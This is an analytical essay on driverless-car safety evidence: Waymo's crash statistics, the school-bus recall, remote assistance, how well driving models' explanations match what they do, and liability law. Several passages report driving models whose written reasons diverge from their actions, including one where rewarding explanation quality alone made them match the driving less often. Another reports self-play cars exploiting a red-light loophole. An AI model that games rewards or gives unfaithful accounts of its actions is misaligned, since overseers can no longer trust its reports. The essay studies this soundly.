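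Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. Their rate was 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas and years, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*. That is a 68% reduction, as reported in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven little, its rate was 4% higher than human drivers'.

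The result depends on human judgement about which crashes were serious enough to count. The researchers counted 64 of Waymo's driverless crashes. Waymo's rate would match the human rate only if they had wrongly excluded about 140 more, which seems unlikely. Many human drivers also fail to report crashes that they should, which makes the human rate look lower than it is.

The IIHS figure of 68% is compatible with Waymo's 95% because it includes many minor crashes and crashes where someone else hit the Waymo car. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles ran into the back of them only 40% less often. For injury crashes, where the two comparisons overlap most, IIHS found an 81% reduction and Waymo reports 82%.

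This agreement between an outside body and the company is the best reason to believe the record. The two are not completely independent, because IIHS had to use Waymo's own mileage figures. Other companies don't publish their mileage, so nobody can calculate their rates. IIHS has asked federal regulators to require standard mileage reports.

### The buses that crash rates missed

Crash rates leave out mistakes that happen to hurt nobody. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station broadcast video of a Waymo car driving round a stopped school bus, and the federal regulator NHTSA opened an inquiry the following month. Atlanta's public schools reported six such cases between May and November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Austin's school district documented 19 in the first months of its school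 year. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that in one of them a pupil had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road.

In many of these cases the car had detected the bus and slowed or stopped for it, then set off again too early. According to the recall documents quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, this happened because Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. While the car waited, the software could classify it as obstructing the bus and drive it past to get out of the way. This closely resembles Danks's example of the ball. A parent at the roadside who saw the car stop would have assumed that it was waiting for the children, and would not have expected it to drive on.

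The crash record could not have revealed this fault. Suppose that a fleet meets 200 school buses that are loading in every million miles and passes all of them illegally, and that one illegal pass in 10,000 injures a child. (These numbers are invented.) The fleet would injure 0.02 more children per million miles, which would raise its overall rate from 0.67 injury crashes to 0.69. That is still 82% below the human rate of 3.77.

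Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon. Waymo told KSAT that updates installed by 17 November had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses (*Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025). It declined, although the district had recorded at least one more violation since the update, according to Wilkins's *Waymo’s Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses*. The district made the more careful argument in terms of calibrated trust, because it did not dispute that Waymo's cars were safe on average and asked for a restriction only during the hours when it had evidence against them.

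Waymo filed a formal recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December, after all of them had received the new software. In January 2026 its cars passed more buses in Austin. On 12 January, a remote worker had wrongly told a car that the bus's signals were off. Another case, on 14 January, involved a bus on a special-needs route, according to the NTSB. Claims Journal reports that when NHTSA opened its recall query in November 2026, it said most of the known violations had happened after Waymo declared the fix complete. The agency is now examining whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later cases.

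The timing doesn't prove that the fix achieved nothing, though it looks bad for Waymo. Waymo drove about as far in Austin in the first half of 2026 as in all the time before that, and more people were probably checking the bus cameras after the publicity. Waymo said it had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). This is some evidence of improvement, but schools close for much of the summer, and a car receives a citation only if somebody records the violation and acts on it.

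Testing the claim that the cars are better than human drivers around buses would require Waymo to publish how many loading buses its cars met and how many they passed. Someone would also need to count how often human drivers pass buses on the same streets. Human drivers are a poor standard here, since several of them also passed the bus on 12 January.

### One fault in every car

A human driver who misunderstands the law on school buses is the only one affected by that misunderstanding, but every Waymo car with the same software had the same fault. In 2026 Waymo issued another recall because its software might let a car enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed. According to NHTSA, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had a remedy. Shared software also helps, because one good correction reaches the whole fleet within days, while human drivers go on making the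 same errors for generations.

Sometimes a shared fault affects many cars at once, as in an outage in the Chinese city of Wuhan, where a single fault stopped many robotaxis. During San Francisco's blackout, by contrast, the trouble began outside the cars, with the traffic lights.

An average failure rate per mile doesn't distinguish between scattered failures and simultaneous ones. Imagine a fleet of 1,000 taxis in which each car breaks down in traffic once every 1,000 days. If the breakdowns are unrelated, the city has about one a day, which causes little disruption. If a shared fault causes them, nothing happens for nearly three years and then all 1,000 cars stop at once, perhaps blocking an ambulance. The average is the same in both cases, but the fire service should care about the difference even if a passenger may not.

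Mileage is also weaker evidence than it appears about faults that affect the whole fleet at once. Over two hundred million miles, the cars have to brake for pedestrians a huge number of times, but perhaps only once or twice do they have to cope with a failed data centre or a faulty update. The fleet could therefore have an almost perfect record of braking for pedestrians and still have almost no record of handling these shared faults.

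### A nine-year-old in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a nine-year-old pupil who had run out from a queue of vehicles near a primary school. The car was travelling at 17 mph before it braked, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier.

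Waymo said its car had slowed to under 6 mph when it hit her and that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If the model is right, the car probably spared her a worse injury.

The two impact speeds imply only a small difference in reaction time. Braking at 7 m/s², a car needs about 3.6 metres to slow from 17 mph to 6 mph, and 1.3 metres to slow to 14 mph. So the modelled driver starts braking about 2.3 metres later, a distance the car covers in 0.3 seconds at 17 mph. A computer could quite plausibly react 0.3 seconds faster than an alert person.

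But the comparison gives the human driver the same speed as the car, and an attentive person might have driven more slowly past a line of cars dropping off children. Braking over a fixed distance at a fixed rate always reduces the *square* of the speed by the same amount. In miles per hour, the Waymo car's braking took off

$$17^2 - 6^2 = 253$$

which is more than $15^2 = 225$. If it had approached at 15 mph and braked just as hard from the same point, it would have stopped before reaching her. The modelled driver's later braking took off only $17^2 - 14^2 = 93$, enough to stop a car doing a little under 10 mph. A real driver at that speed would also have covered less ground before braking, so she could have gone somewhat faster than 10 and still stopped. (This is a rough calculation, because the girl was moving too and a slower car would have met her at a different point.)

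Waymo's claim is therefore about reaction time, while NHTSA is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near a primary school at drop-off time. A car can react faster than any human and still have approached too fast. Judging the approach speed requires a different model that predicts how fast careful people drive past that school at 8:30 in the morning. Researchers could measure those speeds with a roadside camera in about a week.

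A single collision is weak evidence about the overall record. Waymo reports that its cars had seven crashes that injured pedestrians in 271.3 million miles, and that human drivers would have had about 93 over the same distance. But school zones at drop-off time make up a tiny part of those miles, and Waymo doesn't publish a separate rate for them, so a parent at that school has much less evidence to go on than the total mileage suggests.

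### Whose record is it?

The cars that drove these miles could all ask a person for help. The record shows how well Waymo's software and remote workers do together, so it can't by itself show that the software would do as well alone. Waymo doesn't claim that it would, and calls remote assistance "part of the reason" it has been able to expand safely.

Other people contribute to the record too. The school bus fault came to light because a television station had video and school districts checked their cameras. Engineers then changed the software. When cars drove into construction zones, people took the fleet off the freeway. A low crash rate partly reflects these corrections, so it does not show that human judgement has become unnecessary, though supporters of learned systems sometimes treat it as evidence of that.

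Remote workers take seconds to answer, so they can't take credit for the cars braking for pedestrians or avoiding collisions at junctions, which account for a large part of the advantage over human drivers. The record is therefore strong evidence that the software is good at avoiding collisions. It is much weaker evidence of how well the software handles stopped vans, loading buses and police officers holding back traffic, because a worker may have supplied the judgement in those cases or, as in Austin, got it wrong.

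Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers, however carefully, can't separate the software's contribution from that of the people who help it. That requires comparing the cars with and without help. Waymo could randomly divide its fleet into two groups that drive the same streets at the same hours with the same software. One group would get answers to its requests for help as usual. The other would get no answer to certain kinds of request, and its cars would have to wait, choose another route or make a safe stop.

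The experiment could detect only a large effect on injury crashes. If losing remote help doubled the injury crash rate from 0.67 per million miles to 1.34, each group would need to drive about 35 million miles for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At a fleet total of 4 million miles a week, that would take about four months. If losing help raised the rate by only 10%, each group would need about 2.5 billion miles, and the experiment would last more than 20 years. The researchers should therefore also count more frequent events, such as illegal manoeuvres, blocked lanes and journeys the car couldn't finish.

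It would be wrong to withhold help from a car about to pass a school bus, so a road experiment that withholds help should cover only requests where the worst likely result is a delay. For dangerous cases, Waymo could have the software record its own choice before the worker's answer arrives. Independent reviewers could then judge both choices from the recordings without knowing which was the worker's. If the software's choices were at least as good, including on days when something unusual affected the whole city, that would be evidence that it no longer needed the help.

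## Whether explanations make the car's decisions legible

A recording of the software's choice shows reviewers what the car was going to do, but not why. Several companies and research groups want cars to explain their choices too, on a screen, through signals outside the car or in a written sentence. A learned planner could then have some of the transparency of rules that people can inspect.

If a driverless taxi stops in the middle of a block, its passenger may wonder whether something is wrong, and a woman on the kerb may wonder whether the taxi will stay put while she crosses. An engineer reading the log the next day would want to know whether the taxi would stop there again. If the taxi had hit the woman, an investigator would want to know what the software had detected.

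| Who | What they have to decide | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger or driver | Whether to rely on the car, ask for help or take over | Seconds |
| Pedestrian or cyclist | Whether to move in front of the car | A second or two |
| Engineer | What to change so that the car acts differently | Days |
| Crash investigator | What happened, and what would have prevented it | Months |

The message "stopping for a pedestrian" might reassure the passenger, but the pedestrian can't see it, and the engineer and the investigator still have to find out whether it is true.

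### Screens and outside signals

Tesla and Waymo cars have screens that show nearby road users and the car's planned path. A passenger can compare the screen with the street. If the screen doesn't show a cyclist who is riding alongside, the passenger learns about a possible fault before it does any harm.

In a staged system, the screen can show objects from the same list that the planner uses. For an end-to-end model, engineers have to train an extra output to produce the picture, so a cyclist could appear on the screen without having affected the car's path.

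Even an accurate screen doesn't show how the objects on it affected the car's decision. If it shows a pedestrian, a parked van and a short path, the passenger has to guess which of them the taxi stopped for. Passengers will probably guess readily, since Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues (2025) found in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* that people explain what these cars do in terms of purposes.

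A pedestrian waiting to cross in front of a stopped self-driving taxi needs to know that it will stay where it is, but she doesn't need to know why. A lamp or sign on the outside of the taxi could show her that it will stay. Crossing a 3.5-metre lane at 1.4 metres per second takes 2.5 seconds, and a planner that runs ten times a second makes 25 new plans in that time, so a sign that only displayed the current plan could change when she was halfway across. It would be much safer if the taxi's safety check rejected every plan to move off while the sign was lit. She would still have to look for other cars, because the sign wouldn't show whether the next lane was clear.

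In 2020, Hou and colleagues used virtual reality to test signals to cyclists. According to a summary of their work in *Information vs situation* (2025), an Uppsala University study, the signals could make cyclists more confident when merging, but cyclists risked relying on them too much. Confidence is a poor measure of the signals' success, because a cyclist who stops looking over her shoulder may be more confident but less safe.

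### Which part of the image mattered

Engineers can also make an influence map, which colours each part of a camera image by how much it affected the model's output. One simple method is to cover a small square of the image, run the model again and measure how far the path moves:

$$m_i = \lVert \text{path}(I) - \text{path}(I \text{ with square } i \text{ covered}) \rVert$$

Here $I$ is the image and $m_i$ is the influence of square $i$. Doing this for 1,000 squares takes 1,000 extra runs, so the method is more practical for an engineer studying a log than for a passenger in a moving car. Faster methods estimate how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each pixel. If the taxi stopped and the map was brightest over a poster of a person, the engineer would have found a fault. Such a map could also show that a classifier recognises wolves by the snow behind them.

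An influence map shows which pixels affected the model's decision, but not how they affected it. A bright patch over a van could mean that the van caused the car to wait or to pull out. Covering part of the image with a grey square to test its influence can also mislead, because a grey square on the road may look like an obstacle.

Some researchers study attention, the weights a network gives to each part of its input. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, measured it in a model that writes out its reasoning and then a path. While the model was writing the reasoning, 11.5% of the attention in its final layer went to the camera images. While it was writing the path, only 1.8% did, and 27% went to a text description of the car's own motion and route. These figures suggest that the reasoning and the path depended on different information, though they don't prove it,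 because a network can attend to something that makes no difference to its output.

### A sentence and a path from one model

Written reasons seem to solve the problem with maps and screens, because a sentence can state what led to a decision. Wayve built two early systems that produced them. LINGO-1, from 2023, commented on driving and answered questions about it without controlling the car, so its commentary could be no better than a well-informed onlooker's. LINGO-2, from 2024, both drove the car and commented on its driving.

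The chipmaker NVIDIA has since developed a family of open models called Alpamayo. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes how the model gets from camera images to a path:

1. It converts recent camera images and the car's own recent motion into tokens, the units that a language model processes.
2. A language model writes a short "chain of causation", for example that the car is nudging to the right to avoid construction barriers. This takes about 70 milliseconds for 40 tokens.
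3. A second network starts from random values for the car's acceleration and steering over roughly the next six seconds. In five steps, taking about 9 milliseconds, it refines them into a path.

Including the image processing, the whole cycle takes 99 milliseconds. Each refinement step has the form

$$a_{\text{new}} = a + \delta\, v(a, o, r)$$

where $a$ is the current list of accelerations and steering values, $\delta$ is the step size and $v$ is the correction that the network calculates. The correction can depend on $r$, the written reason, which is why one might expect the reason to shape the path. But it can also depend on $o$, the images and the car's motion. Nothing in the formula prevents the network from working out the path from $o$ and ignoring $r$.

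The training data are another reason for doubt. Human annotators and a language model wrote reasons for the driving in NVIDIA's 700,000 recorded clips. To avoid hindsight, they had to choose causes that were visible in the two seconds before the driver's decision, but they were still inferring why someone else had braked. Alpamayo therefore learned to write what an observer would write about a human driver, from labels that contained no information about what was happening inside its own network.

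Dinh and Khan (2026) observe in *Reasoning-aware Speculative Decoding for Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models in Autonomous Driving* that most of the tokens in a driving model's written reasons can be predicted from the car's past motion, and only a small fraction need fresh visual evidence. They used this to produce the reasons about four times faster. If a car has been driving steadily in its lane, "keeping lane because the road is clear" will usually be right even if the model has barely used the image.

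Learning to write reasons seems to have improved the driving. In 75 difficult simulated scenes, Alpamayo left the road in 11%, compared with 17% for a version that produced only paths. This is some evidence that the reasons affect the path, but learning to describe causes could have improved the network's representation of the street without the written reason affecting any particular decision.

NVIDIA released the weights of a much larger model, Alpamayo 2 Super, in August 2026, according to NVIDIA's *LLM Info*. In its announcement, NVIDIA says that developers need to be able to "inspect, validate and trust" a car's decisions, and the model can link its answers to regions of the image. But NVIDIA mainly intends it to run in data centres and train smaller models for cars. The large model's reasons would at best explain its own choices, so the smaller model that drives the car would need separate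 tests.

### Do the words match the driving?

The easiest check is whether the car does what its explanation describes. NVIDIA's software converts the car's path into simple actions, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and extracts the intended action from the explanation. The score is 1 if the two match in both speed and steering, and 0 otherwise. *Alpamayo-R1* reports average scores for a small version of the model after different kinds of training.

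| Training | Quality of reasons (0 to 5) | Agreement with path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| With a reward for good reasons | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| With rewards for good reasons and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| With rewards for good reasons, agreement and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

When NVIDIA rewarded a driving model only for explanations that another model rated highly, the explanations got much better but matched the driving less often. A developer who read only the explanations would have thought the model was becoming easier to understand. Also rewarding agreement between the explanations and the driving fixed most of the mismatch.

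An outside test of the released models gave much lower figures. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) selected scenes in which the written reason committed the car to moving left or right, then checked which side the path ended on. Alpamayo 1.5's path ended on the stated side in 71 of 155 scenes, slightly worse than chance, and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121. For AutoVLA, an academic model, the path matched in 187 of 202 scenes in one set and 66 of 74 in another.

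This test is probably too strict for Alpamayo. Some of its sentences describe nudges, such as moving right to clear a stopped truck. A car can nudge right as described and still finish to the left of where it started if it then returns to its lane or the road bends left. On the first set of scenes, AutoVLA's "left" and "right" paths typically ended about seven metres apart, which suggests that many were turns and therefore easier to score. A fairer test would measure the largest sideways movement from the centre of the lane. The result does show that someone who reads "right" can't tell on which side the car will end up, but it doesn't show that half of Alpamayo's stated directions are false.

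Agreement between a car's explanation and its action is limited evidence that the explanation gives the real reason, even if agreement is measured perfectly. The explanation "stopping for the red light" scores 1 whenever the car stops, even if it stopped only because the vehicle in front did.

### Taking away the stated cause

A faithful explanation gives the actual cause of a decision, while a plausible one only has to make sense. An engineer can test whether an explanation is faithful by changing the stated cause and checking whether the action changes. If the model's explanation is that the car is slowing for a pedestrian, the engineer can remove the pedestrian from every camera frame, leave everything else unchanged, and run the model again to see whether the car still slows.

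| New reason | New path | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't mention her | Keeps its speed | The original reason was probably right |
| Doesn't mention her | Still slows | Something else was enough to slow the car |
| Still mentions her | Keeps its speed | She affected the path, but the text doesn't follow the images |
| Still mentions her | Still slows | Neither the text nor the path depended on seeing her |

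Editing the pedestrian out of the scene may not show whether she was a reason for the car to stop. If the traffic light is also red, the car will stop without her, even though it might have stopped for her alone. The engineer then has to change the light alone, remove the pedestrian alone, and then do both. Removing something irrelevant, such as a bicycle chained to a fence, also helps check that the editing itself doesn't alter the car's path.

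Manalu and colleagues ran this kind of test on 425 cases from AutoVLA and the two Alpamayo models, using software that erases an object along with its shadows and reflections. They discarded cases in which traces remained. None of the new reasons relied on the erased object still being there, which is good evidence that the text depends on what the cameras show. But the new path didn't always match the new reason. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5 first wrote that it was nudging right because of a stopped truck. After the edit, it wrote that it was nudging left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its path hardly changed. The researchers give examples of this mismatch but no rate, so it is unclear how common it is.

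They also edited the written reason while leaving the images alone. Any change of wording might disturb the path slightly, so they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase. For comparison, they blanked the cameras, which moved Alpamayo 1.5's path by an average of 3.28 metres. The table gives the average effect of each edit as a percentage of the average effect of blanking the cameras.

| Model | Reason deleted | Decision rewritten to be wrong | Decision taken from another scene |
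|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.2% | 19.5% | 14.5% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 6.8% | 14.9% | 2.2% |
| AutoVLA, on the same scenes | 25.9% | 10.1% | 4.3% |
| ORION, on other scenes | 7.4% | −0.7% | 0.9% |

AutoVLA's path changed more when the text was missing than when it was wrong. A wrong reason noticeably changed Alpamayo 1.5's path, but deleting the reason made almost no difference, so the model can apparently find much the same path without it. Manalu and colleagues write that the two Alpamayo models differ only in their later training, which included reinforcement learning for the newer one. That might explain the different results, but NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1.5* (2026) also lists a newer underlying language model.

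Manalu and colleagues conclude that the car's stated reasons are only weakly coupled to its driving, which limits what those reasons can explain. Their figures are better evidence for the weak coupling than for the limit on explanation. If the cameras show a pedestrian, a safe car should ignore text edited to say "the path ahead is clear". An explanation can also be accurate without controlling anything, just as a speedometer shows a car's speed without causing it. Editing the scene is a better test of whether the explanation is true than editing the text, which shows whether the words affect the driving.

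Song and colleagues found a wider gap between written reasoning and planned driving in models they had trained themselves. Replacing the stated decision with a contradictory one from another scene lowered the planning score only from 92.56 to 92.39. A model that had no camera images and wrote no reasoning scored 92.92, but one that lacked the description of the car's motion and route scored 54.56. When the researchers mirrored the sideways part of the car's past movement, the planned direction flipped, but the written reasoning still supported the original direction in every sample they inspected.

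These results are alarming, but the plans covered only three seconds, and a car can often do well for that long by continuing as before. A benchmark on which a model does as well without visual input as with it is a poor test of how a car responds to pedestrians. The experiment therefore gives more reason to worry about how developers test these models than about the cars on the road.

### What explanations do to drivers and passengers

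People may benefit from explanations even if these only loosely reflect what the software does, and several experiments have studied their effects. In *Why did my car just do that?* (2014), Koo, Kwac and colleagues put 64 students in a simulated car that braked by itself for hazards. About a second before the car braked, one group heard "Car is braking", another heard "Obstacle ahead", a third heard "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead", and a fourth heard nothing.

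Students who heard only what the car was doing ran over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who also heard the reason. Koo and colleagues suggest that hearing only "Car is braking" made drivers feel that the car was in charge, so they paid less attention to their own steering. The combined message had the safest result but made drivers more anxious and annoyed, and they preferred hearing the reason alone.

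This was the only one of six driving measures that differed significantly between the groups. If the messages had no effect and the six measures were independent, at least one would show a difference this strong about 6% of the time. The finding is plausible but needs to be replicated, and it concerns people who were steering, not robotaxi passengers.

In a larger experiment on wrong explanations, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (*What Did My Car Say?*, 2024) showed 232 people short videos of simulated rides and analysed 24 different scenes. Each participant saw the same ride three times, once with a correct explanation, once with an explanation that gave the wrong reason for the right action, and once with an explanation that got both the action and the reason wrong. The driving was identical and always correct. The average ratings below come from Kaufman (*Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle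 Interaction in Complex Systems*, 2025), and higher numbers are better.

| Explanation | Comfort in relying on the car | Confidence in its driving |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.65 | 5.16 |
| Wrong reason | 2.43 | 3.68 |
| Wrong action and wrong reason | 1.60 | 2.84 |

Participants rated the driving lower because of faulty explanations. This could be quite sensible, although Kaufman and colleagues call it surprising. If a car brakes for a cyclist but reports a traffic cone, it may have misidentified the cyclist and might not brake for the next one. This inference holds only if the explanation and the driving depend on the same perception. Where the two are only loosely connected, people who judge the driving by the explanation will reject competent cars and rely on incompetent ones.

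The effect may differ in size on real rides. Most participants were young, they watched from a safe place, and they saw the same ride three times, which made the differences in the explanation obvious.

Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan told DBusiness that explanations promote trust only if people get them before the car acts. Alpamayo generates its reason only a few milliseconds before its path. Speaking a short sentence takes about three seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 42 metres. A useful spoken reason would therefore have to describe a plan made several seconds before the car acts, and the car might drop that plan in the meantime.

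In the newer Uppsala experiment, 206 people looked at pictures of two drives with either a minimal or a detailed display. The amount of information significantly affected their trust and comfort. How much of the driving they would hand over depended on the display, the road and what happened there. In one drive, the car slowed to 20 km/h on an empty suburban street before a school came into view from behind some trees. This is a good case for an explanation, because the driver couldn't yet see why the car had slowed.

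### Better judgement or just more trust?

Supporters hope that explanations will calibrate people's trust, so that they rely on the car when it is right and step in when it is wrong. Sceptics worry that explanations will make people trust the car more whether or not it is right. The experiments by Koo and Kaufman can't settle this, because the automation in them never made a mistake for participants to catch.

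Trust is a bad target for explanations. *Information vs situation* describes an experiment by Ha and colleagues in which, in high-risk situations, people trusted the car most when it gave no explanation and least when it explained the causes of its actions. In low-risk situations the pattern reversed. A company that wanted only to maximise trust would therefore explain the car's actions in low-risk situations but not in high-risk ones, when a driver most needs information.

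Explanations help a driver catch the car's mistakes only if they sound different when the car is wrong. Suppose a level 2 car makes 1,000 manoeuvres, ten of them mistakes, and the driver takes over whenever the explanation sounds odd. If the explanations sound odd for eight of the mistakes and 20 of the correct manoeuvres, the driver takes over 28 times and prevents eight mistakes, which makes the explanations a useful warning system. If the explanations always sound sensible, they don't help the driver prevent any mistakes, and they may lead the driver to watch the road less carefully.

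Training a model to write better reasons can correct its mistakes or merely hide them. In one Alpamayo example, the model first overlooked some construction barriers, then described them correctly after further training. But if training only teaches a model to sound sensible, it removes the strange sentences that would have alerted the driver without fixing the mistake behind them. Reading the explanations won't show which has happened, but running the model again with the barriers removed from the images might.

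A useful explanation has to let somebody predict what the car would do in a slightly different scene, early enough to act on the prediction. For example, some Waymo cars stopped for school buses and then drove past them. The explanation "waiting for a school bus" would have been true and would have satisfied most passengers, but an engineer would have needed a report such as "moving off to avoid obstructing the bus" to know at once what to change.

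Crash investigators have the least use for a written explanation from the car. MIT CSAIL's research project *The Car Can Explain!* is based on the expectation that police, insurers and injured people will want an accurate and unambiguous account of a crash. In Tempe, investigators built such an account from the software's logged classifications and predictions, without any written reasons. For a model like Alpamayo, they would need the camera images, the exact version of the software and the random numbers it used to generate the path, because different numbers can produce a different path. They could then replay the crash with the pedestrian or the parked van removed to find out what the car had responded to. If the company had kept only the written explanation, investigators would have no way to check it, even if it sounded plausible.

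## Who answers for a decision no person made

Investigators who replay a crash may learn exactly what the car responded to without finding anyone to blame. Suppose a car trained by self-play drives round a red light through the oncoming lane, as the Tartu models sometimes did in simulation, and hits a cyclist. No engineer programmed that manoeuvre, and nobody in the car chose it. The cyclist will want compensation and will want the company to fix the fault. She may also feel that somebody wronged her, though it isn't obvious who.

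### Matthias's responsibility gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that learning machines break the usual link between running a machine and answering for what it does. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. It is fair to blame someone for what a machine does only if they could have predicted its behaviour and made it behave differently.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody usually could. If a brake pedal sticks, the manufacturer could have designed or tested it better.
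3. A learning machine's behaviour comes from its experience, so its manufacturer and operator cannot, in principle, predict what it will do.
4. It is therefore unfair to blame either of them when the machine does harm.

In Matthias's view, society must either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or live with a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't bridge.

The third step is the weakest when the machine is a car. Engineers can't predict what a trained planner will do in every scene, but they can often estimate how frequently it will make a certain kind of mistake. The Tartu researchers discovered the red-light loophole by looking through their model's violations one at a time. A company that now trained a car on the same reward could hardly claim that the result was unforeseeable. Companies can also test a frozen version of their software before releasing it,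 so that a car doesn't learn new behaviour between the last test and a crash.

A company may test its cars thoroughly and still have one fail in a way that nobody has seen before, leaving no one clearly to blame. The same can happen with human drivers. If a man with no history of epilepsy has his first seizure at the wheel, few people would blame him for the crash, although the people he hits still need compensation.

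### Deciding beforehand who will answer

One reply to Matthias is to decide who will answer for a harm before it happens. The law already does this for some harms that nobody could have prevented. In Germany, the keeper of a vehicle is generally liable for injuries it causes, even if nobody drove badly. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victim, who doesn't first have to work out what happened inside a neural network. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

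A new EU directive on product liability treats software as a product. A court can presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult for an injured person to prove and the person shows that a defect was likely. The directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

These laws settle who pays, not who deserves blame, as a defender of Matthias could point out. But compensation and repair may matter more to the cyclist than punishment, and a company can provide both. Making the company pay also gives it a reason to look for faults before they hurt anyone. The philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin suggested in 2015 that everyone who uses self-driving cars could share the cost through a tax or compulsory insurance, because they all impose a similar risk and luck decides whose car crashes. This seems fair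 to the users, but it would weaken the maker's reason to improve the car unless insurers could recover their money from the maker.

Assigning liability to a company doesn't satisfy the tracing condition either, since a company could pay every claim without employing anyone who understands why its cars behave as they do.

### A supervisor who absorbs the blame

Another way to close the gap is to put a person in charge of the car and blame that person when it crashes. But Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how a human operator with little control over an automated system can take the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the company behind it. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside.

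Elish studied well-known accidents and their media coverage, including the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators thought an indicator light meant that a valve had closed, but it showed only that the controls had sent the signal to close it. The operators made mistakes, but the information in the control room was misleading. Elish worries that people looking for the cause of such an accident will blame the nearest human, because they are used to thinking of responsibility as belonging to an individual.

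University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'*, a summary of Elish's work, points out that the phrase "human in the loop" encourages blaming the human by suggesting that human judgement can always override the machine. That blame may be unreasonable, because a supervisor may have had too little time or the wrong information. In those cases, demanding human oversight can make the roads more dangerous.

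Suppose a software fault will cause $10 million of harm a year and would cost $4 million a year to prevent. A company that has to pay for all the harm will prevent it. Now suppose the law requires a supervisor who can catch one in ten of the mistakes. Courts blame the supervisor for most of the others, so the company pays only $3 million. It no longer saves money by dealing with the fault, and it leaves the fault alone. The harm is $9 million a year with the supervisor, and would have been zero without one. (The numbers are invented, and a company might also act to protect its reputation.)

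Some supervisors deserve blame. The safety driver in Tempe, for example, was looking away from a danger she could probably have dealt with. But Uber's decisions also contributed to the crash, and prosecutors charged her and not Uber. Blaming a careless supervisor doesn't rule out blaming the company that relied on her, and a court that blames only the supervisor does nothing to change the car that the next one will supervise.

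### A person, a company or a level of performance

Lawmakers can require a person to oversee the car, make a company answer for it, or set a standard for how well it has to drive. Most recent laws combine these requirements.

| Law | Human role | Who mainly answers | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Someone who can take over, for some cars only | Authorised company or licensed operator | Careful and competent human driver |
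| German law of 2021 | Technical supervisor, who can work remotely | Vehicle's keeper, with duties on the manufacturer and supervisor | Obeys traffic law and can reach a safe stop |
| UN regulation of 2026 | Depends on the car's design | Manufacturer | Competent and careful human driver |
| California law of 2026 | Remote staff and on-site technicians | Manufacturer | Duties to respond, with no new test of driving |

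Britain puts most of the responsibility on companies. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car counts as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone controlling it or watching the road in case they need to step in. Each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", which is responsible for how the car drives, and a service with nobody in charge aboard also needs a licensed operator.

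Some British cars will still need a person who can take over. While the car is driving itself, this "user-in-charge" is generally immune from prosecution for the way it drives. If the car signals the user to take over, the immunity ends when the time allowed for responding runs out. The car must give enough warning and deal safely with a user who doesn't respond. The length of the warning will matter a great deal, since some drivers need much longer than others to take control. The Act doesn't give this immunity to someone supervising a level 2 car, who is still its driver in law. That person is probably the most likely to become a moral crumple zone. In 2025 the government said it would bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

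German law comes closest to having a person make the decision about the stopped van. The 2021 law requires a "technical supervisor", who doesn't have to watch the car continuously. If the car can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must stop safely, suggest a manoeuvre and send the supervisor the information needed to decide whether to approve it. If the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the car must refuse and stay safely stopped.

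These duties begin with a signal from the car, so the supervisor isn't expected to catch mistakes the car never flags. The vehicle's keeper must also take out insurance that covers the supervisor. A prosecutor could still charge a supervisor who negligently approved a dangerous manoeuvre, but the law gives the supervisor a specific decision to make and the information needed to make it, unlike a safety driver with one second to react.

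### How far the EU's oversight rule reaches

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the best-known legal requirement for human oversight of AI. It requires the makers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Supervisors are also expected to remain aware that they may rely on the system too much, which the article calls "automation bias".

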